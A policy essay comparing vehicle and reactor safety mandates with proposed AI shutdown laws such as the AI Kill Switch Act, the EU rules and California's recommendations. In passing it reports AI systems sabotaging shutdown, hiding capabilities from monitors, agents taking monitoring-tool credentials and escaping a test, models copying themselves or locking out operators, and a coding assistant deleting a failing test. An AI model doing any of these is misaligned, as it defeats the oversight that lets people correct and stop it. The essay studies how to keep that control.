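US vehicle regulation is a useful comparison because carmakers often install a safety function before the law requires it. A brake-throttle override cuts engine power when the driver presses the brake while the accelerator is also down. It drew attention in 2009, when a floor mat trapped the accelerator of a Lexus in California and four people died. Toyota recalled millions of vehicles and began to add the override to new models.

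In 2012 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, proposed requiring the override on all new light vehicles, but it never issued a final rule. Most manufacturers were already adding the feature. It was mostly a software change, and Toyota's recalls, lawsuits and later $1.2 billion settlement with the Justice Department showed what leaving it out could cost. A mandate would still have guaranteed a minimum performance and covered any manufacturer that did not add the override, but would have prevented few additional crashes.

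In 2016, twenty carmakers with more than 99% of the US market voluntarily agreed to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new light vehicles by September 2022. NHTSA expected this to happen three years sooner than it could under a formal rule. The companies largely kept their promise, but the standard was low. A system could qualify by slowing the car modestly in a test at 12 or 25 mph, and it didn't have to detect pedestrians.

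NHTSA therefore issued a rule in 2024. As adopted, it requires new light vehicles to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. No vehicle has to comply before September 2029. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year and cost about $23 per vehicle. The carmakers' main trade association sued in January 2025, arguing that the requirements were not practicable with available technology.

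The voluntary promise put the equipment in cars quickly. Buyers could see that a car had it but couldn't easily tell how well it worked at 60 mph or in the dark, so carmakers had less reason to compete on that. A performance mandate is most useful for qualities like these, which customers can't check.

### Five conditions for a common requirement

These cases support binding every vendor when the following conditions hold:

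- **The vendors share the hazard.** A common component is not necessary, but the same failure must be able to cause similar harm in each product.
- **The regulator can state the fix without choosing one design.** It can specify a stopping distance, for example, or a fault that the safety function must survive.
- **Vendors have weak reasons to act alone.** This is common when the accident is rare, outsiders bear the harm, or customers can't judge the protection.
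- **Evidence from one product applies to the others.** If it does not, the regulator may repeat the mistake of April 1979.
- **The benefit justifies the cost for the whole class.** The cost includes spurious trips and new hazards, and a regulator may need separate answers for old and new products.

| Case | Shared hazard | Design-neutral fix | Weak incentives | Evidence transfers | Justified cost | Outcome |
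|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant pumps | Yes, with different margins | Yes, as a result | No clear sign | Only partly | Not for one automatic trip | Common goal, separate methods |
| Failed shutdown | Yes, with different consequences | Mostly | Yes | Yes, for shared causes | Yes for most measures, marginal for a Westinghouse diverse scram | Rule with duties that vary by make |
| Brake-throttle override | Yes | Yes | No, after Toyota | Yes | Probably | No mandate |
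| Emergency braking | Yes | Yes | Yes, for performance | Yes, through common tests | Yes, on NHTSA's estimate | Mandate after voluntary adoption |

A requirement can also bind only part of a class. If only two makes have the hazard, as with the diverse scram requirement, the regulator should name both the makes and the physical property that creates the hazard. A rule for "reactors in which the core's natural feedback is too weak for more than 10% of the fuel cycle" would have automatically covered a Westinghouse plant once a fuel change gave it that property.

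Waiting for all five conditions is sometimes too cautious. When a failure could kill many people, a regulator may have to act before it has good evidence about every product. A temporary order with an early review date suits that situation. The 1979 bulletins were a reasonable first response to a serious accident, and the NRC limited their harm by asking for further analysis in June and reversing the instruction in July.

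### When everyone installs the same equipment

A generic requirement can lead every vendor to buy the same device. Suppose ten robot makers each design their own emergency-stop module, and each design has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw. On average, one fleet has a flawed module. If the flaws are unrelated, the chance that all ten fleets have one is one in ten billion. If the makers instead share a module that gets more testing and has a 2% chance of a flaw, the average falls to 0.2 fleets, but there is now a 2% chance that every fleet has the same flaw.

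If a flawed module causes occasional injuries in separate warehouses, the shared module is preferable because it causes fewer injuries on average. If the main danger is that everything stops at once, as when robotaxis block a city's streets, separate designs are worth some loss of average reliability. The calculation also overstates the benefit of separate designs, since vendors may buy the same sensor, copy the same standard or train on the same data.

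One clear advantage of shared equipment is that when one user finds the fault after a failure, all the others know where to look, as plant owners did after Salem. To benefit from this, a regulator needs the power to order a quick inspection and a list of the products that contain the device.

### Common results and common designs

A regulator can require a result only if somebody can check it. A test driver can check on a track whether emergency braking stops a car, but reactor shutdown is expected to fail too rarely for testing to confirm its reliability. By the 3/n rule, showing a failure probability below 0.000012, the level NRC staff expected for three of the four reactor makes, would take 250,000 demands without a failure. Westinghouse reactors had produced about 10,000 demands by 1995. The NRC therefore specified diversity and independence, which engineers can inspect, instead of a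 reliability level.

Learned controllers call for requirements on both results and design. A regulator can test whether a warehouse robot stops before it reaches a dummy, but not whether its policy will stop it in every situation. The regulator can reasonably require every vendor to pass the stopping test and, where failure could seriously injure someone, to include a stop that works regardless of the policy's weights. Neither requirement prescribes a laser scanner or a particular relay.

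The 300 mm/s threshold for detecting people shows why a common level of protection matters more than a common speed. At that speed, a 100 kg robot has 4.5 joules of kinetic energy and a loaded 1,000 kg truck has 45. The truck would have to slow to about 95 mm/s to match the robot's energy. If accidents showed that the threshold was too high, lowering it to 200 mm/s for everyone would still leave people near heavy trucks with less protection than people near light robots. A limit on the force a robot may exert on a person, with a common test, would protect people more evenly. Vendors could meet it with lower speeds, better detection or soft bumpers.

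Evidence about learned policies also transfers less well between vendors than evidence about hardware. One vendor's robot may fail to recognise a person in a dark coat because of its training images, while another vendor's robot does not. That failure justifies testing every vendor's robots with dark coats, but not making every vendor retrain. If several vendors build on the same foundation model, however, their robots may all share the flaw. The regulator should then define the class as every product that uses that model.

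## What do current and proposed rules require?

As of December 2026, none of the main rules and proposals written with learned controllers in mind explicitly requires the shutdown mechanism to sit outside the trained weights. Some come close, for example by forbidding a machine from changing its own safety limits. The rules and proposals differ in whether they mandate an outcome (the robot stops before it reaches a person), a design (a separate circuit stops it) or a test (an independent laboratory checks that it stops).

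### Learned components in and around a safety function

The standards for safety functions are older than modern neural networks. IEC 61508, the general standard behind the process-plant standard IEC 61511, lists AI fault correction as "not recommended" for safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above. In January 2024, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that gives non-binding advice on using AI in or near safety functions. It classifies learned components by their role.

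| Usage level | Role of the learned component | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes decisions inside the safety function | The policy's own learned stop, if it counts as the protection |
| A2 | Belongs to the safety system but can't decide what the function does | A network that checks the scanner for dirt |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety function | A program that suggests zone sizes |
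| C | Sits outside the safety function but affects it indirectly | The driving policy, which changes how often the scanner has to act |
| D | Sits outside, with enough separation that it can't affect the function | A network that sorts orders on another computer |

TR 5469 also divides the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough to develop and check Class I. They are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify the properties the component needs and find ways to show it has them. For Class III, no known method yet reduces the risk enough. A small pressure controller that software can verify might qualify for Class II. A large vision network that must recognise people would have much more difficulty qualifying, so the cautious choice is to keep it at level C and put the protection elsewhere. TR 5469 describes suitable arrangements, including a supervisor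 that keeps the AI within limits and a non-AI backup, much like Simplex.

Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still a draft in 2025. It has three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. A technical specification can set requirements, but a vendor has to meet them only if a law, a customer or a certifier requires it.

Nuclear regulators have also issued only advice on AI. In September 2024 the Canadian, British and US regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It recommends that designers consider how much autonomy the AI has and what would happen if it failed, and that they apply established safety engineering to the system around it. It leaves the choice of methods to the plant owner. For a US reactor, the binding rule on where the shutdown system sits is still Criterion 24, which requires the protection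 system to keep working when the control system fails, whether the controller is a relay or a neural network.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation 2023/1230 is law, but its main duties apply only from 20 January 2027. Until then, machinery makers follow the 2006 directive it replaces.

The new regulation permits learned safety functions. It lists "safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning among the products that an independent body must assess, so the maker's own declaration of compliance isn't enough. The same applies to learned safety functions built into a larger machine. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so a vendor could argue that a network with frozen weights doesn't evolve. Because weights are commonly frozen before sale, many learned shutdown functions might then avoid independent assessment.

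Other requirements apply to control systems more generally, and several of them concern authority over the limit:

- The maker sets the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings in a way that could create a hazard, and this includes changes during learning.
- A fault in the control system's hardware, software or logic must not lead to a hazardous situation.
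- Once somebody has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping.
- Most machines need an emergency stop that works in every operating mode.
- A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time.

The maker can choose the sensors, the logic and the means of stopping. A network could in principle perform the emergency stop, but the maker would have to show that no fault in the weights could block it, which is very hard for a large network and easy for a relay. These requirements mostly specify outcomes, but for a dangerous machine they lead almost inevitably to separate equipment. They are a sensible model for other laws because they allow a better design if somebody can prove that it works.

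### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but these duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in the supply of gas, water and electricity, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as lifts. Cars and aircraft follow separate legislation.

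Every high-risk system will need a way for a person to intervene, which the developer can build in or provide for by specifying measures for the customer to take. The article does not specify where the stop has to sit or how quickly it must work. A button that sends the model a message to halt might count as a "similar procedure", although it would depend on the same weights as the rest of the model's behavior. The "safe state" requirement is more demanding because the developer has to work out what that state is.

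Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human intervention, not automatic shutdowns. The Uber car that crashed in Tempe had an operator who could stop it, but she was looking down. The article requires developers to help overseers stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system, but awareness won't help when a hazard develops in a second. Article 15, on robustness, mentions backup and fail-safe plans as an option.

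### UN rules on automated driving

EU members, Britain, Japan and other countries use UN vehicle regulations to approve new models. The United States does not, so these regulations don't bind robotaxis in San Francisco.

UN Regulation No. 157 has been in force since 2021 and covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. It sets measurable outcomes. For example, when a slower vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if the time left before impact exceeds

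v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the difference in speed. At a difference of 10 m/s, this comes to 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m. The formula allows 0.35 seconds for the system to react and then assumes braking at 6 m/s². The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Authorities test the car and audit the maker's safety analysis.

The regulation also lets the driver take control by steering or braking. If the system asks the driver to take over and gets no response for ten seconds, it must stop the car with its hazard lights on, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². These rules allow the maker to use one network for both driving and stopping, as long as the car passes the tests and the audit finds the design sound.

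A broader draft UN regulation would cover cars that drive themselves without a human fallback. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 for a vote in June. New UN regulations take at least six months to enter into force, so it could not bind manufacturers before the end of 2026. Its central requirement is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer chooses the architecture and has to defend it. This flexibility suits a technology that is changing quickly, but how well the approach works depends heavily on how well the authorities can judge the argument.

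### The AI Kill Switch Act

US lawmakers have proposed more direct rules for large AI models. The most detailed is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would add a section to the Homeland Security Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January, or he will have to introduce it again.

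A model is covered if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a model or a system containing it, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar interface, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. Read literally, the revenue test could leave out a company's newest model, which earned nothing in the year before its release. The Department of Homeland Security could close that gap when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days and then every year.

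Within the same 90 days, the department would have to write rules that require each covered company to be able to:

- stop the model from processing requests,
- end users' access to it,
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk, and
- shut the system down.

The department would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, including slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, and moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Under the text as introduced, throttling is only one of the measures the department must consider, although the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the ability to throttle a model as a requirement of the act.

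Four kinds of "covered incident" would allow a federal order:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
- The model does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The developer or operator loses control, for instance because the model pursues a goal they did not intend, changes its safety restrictions or gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

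A company would have 15 days to report an incident. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. The department would verify compliance by audit, inspection or other means.

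A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in effect. The request would fail if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that earns the minimum $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day from its model, so even the lower fine would exceed its daily revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the higher fine would be about 15% of daily revenue, which might not be enough to make it give up a profitable model.

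### Where the bill would put the switch

The bill does not allow trained refusal to be the only shutdown mechanism, because a model that refuses requests is still processing them. The required capabilities belong in the accounts and computing clusters around the model. The company can decide how to build them and does not have to make the switch inaccessible to the model. A model with administrator rights could therefore interfere with a switch that meets every requirement in the bill. The agents that obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool posed a similar risk.

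Under the first trigger, a model has already sabotaged an instruction to shut down. The department would then order the company to shut it down, possibly with the mechanism that has just failed. The bill does not require diverse shutdown mechanisms, such as a second switch at the network level when the first works through the cluster's own software.

The text also does not require a test of the switch before an emergency. The department's audits would take place after an order, although its rules could require earlier ones. A violation caused by a technical defect would not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This exception is reasonable for a late form, but it could also excuse a company whose untested switch fails when somebody needs it.

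The bill also might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. Broadband Breakfast adds that the test used a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others. Lieu's office nevertheless presents the bill as a solution to the problems the incident caused. A lawyer could argue that the exception ended when the agents left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. Explicitly limiting the exception to behaviour that stays inside the test environment would be better.

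### The Senate bill and California's recommendations

US Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and leave the decision to use it with the company. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. A single objection blocks unanimous consent, so the bill must now go through regular Senate procedure.

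A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, focuses on having independent organisations assess large developers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could therefore act before an accident and during development.

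On 18 November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations from his Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists state safety standards, independent testing during training and deployment, and power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Developers would also need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would use this power when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system.

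These are only recommendations. State legislators could introduce bills starting 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on shutdown authority and incident reporting.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | FRONTIER Act | California recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In a House committee on 26 November | Blocked from fast passage on 16 September | Introduced in the House in July | No law yet |
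| Who can order a stop | Homeland Security | The company | Secretary of Commerce | The state, if the company refuses |
| When | After a covered incident | When the company decides | Facing an imminent catastrophic risk | In an emergency |
| What it mainly mandates | An outcome: the ability to stop | A design feature: a kill switch | A test: independent assessment | An outcome and a test |

The most useful addition in the California recommendations is that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down. A drill would reveal a forgotten copy or an expired password in time to fix it. The recommendations would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and have the state consider assigning auditors to companies, which currently choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR, one of the auditing organisations, told a California Senate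 hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

State and federal rules could conflict. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its two lead sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline on 19 November that would let states keep stricter laws. Lieu also wants federal rules to set a minimum. A shared minimum makes sense because a company can't easily run one shutdown system for California and another for Texas, and the hazard can cross state borders.

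### Who decides, and on what grounds?

The most common objection is about who would use the switch. The summary under the headline of Frazier (2026), *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, calls it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Lieu and Moran's bill is fairly clear about who would use it. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the company would carry out every order and that the department would get no direct access to its servers.

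The grounds for an order are much less clear. The threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million applies to only one of the four triggers. Another trigger, loss of control, requires no harm, only that the model pursues an unintended goal outside testing. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make a program look finished arguably does that. The department would have to respond proportionately, which should rule out shutting down a model over one deleted file, but companies and courts would need a more precise definition. Requiring a minimum level of actual or likely harm would help.

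Critics also fear deliberate misuse. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that officials are far more likely to misuse the power than to stop a cyberattack with it. That concern has some basis. According to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic in 2026 under a law meant for foreign adversaries, and a federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation.

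The government would still have power over AI models if the bill were rejected. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of so many users, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that no coherent legal framework governs when or by what standard the government should use such power. Lieu's office cites the same episode as a reason for the bill, which would require a stated incident, consultation, a proportionate response, a report to Congress and a route to court.

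That is an improvement on the export order, but the official who issues an order also decides whether to reconsider it, and the process can take a week. The bill would also let the Secretary identify individual accounts for suspension because they risk breaking the law or merely the company's terms of service. The emergency power requires a covered incident, but the text does not clearly limit suspensions to accounts connected with that incident. Congress should add that limit.

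Reason's article also calls the bill a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so it can't have been written in response.

### Dependent services and the level of protection

Paul asked in the Senate whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study would cause delay. Under the House bill, most medical software would fall far below the revenue threshold, so its makers would not have to build a kill switch. The software could still stop working if it runs on a covered model that the government shuts down.

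Under the bill, the department would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to move dependent services to a backup. It would not have to act on either point. Users would learn of an order only after the department issued it. A hospital would therefore need its own fallback, whatever the final rules require of the developer.

Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop competing to do better. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that good controls let developers release products faster and win customers in riskier markets. Both effects are plausible. Customers never see a shutdown switch working, so they would find it even harder to judge than the automatic brakes that carmakers installed voluntarily. Publishing the results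 of regular drills would therefore give companies a better reason to exceed the minimum.

### Models that resist, and weights already released

Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the technical objection that models may copy themselves, hide their motives or disable the switch. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a scenario in which an AI has changed its servers' passwords and locked out the people trying to stop it. The bill's supporters use similar evidence to argue for it. In Lieu's press release, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute cites controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to other servers.

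A shutdown switch is still worth having if a model might resist it, but the switch should be specified more carefully. In the Examiner's scenario, the company would need a way to shut the model down that doesn't depend on those passwords, such as staff who can disconnect the machines by hand. A rule could require that the shutdown work even if the model controls every account it can reach, and leave the method to each company.

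TechRound notes that a capability may also already be "out in the wild" by the time a government has the legal authority to halt it. The House bill covers only companies that offer a model as a service, so it probably wouldn't cover a developer that only publishes its weights for download. The department must consider how developers release weights when it updates the definitions, and it could extend the rules to these developers, but a developer's switch still couldn't recall copies already downloaded. The bill could cover a cloud company that hosts such a model and earns $500 million a year from it.
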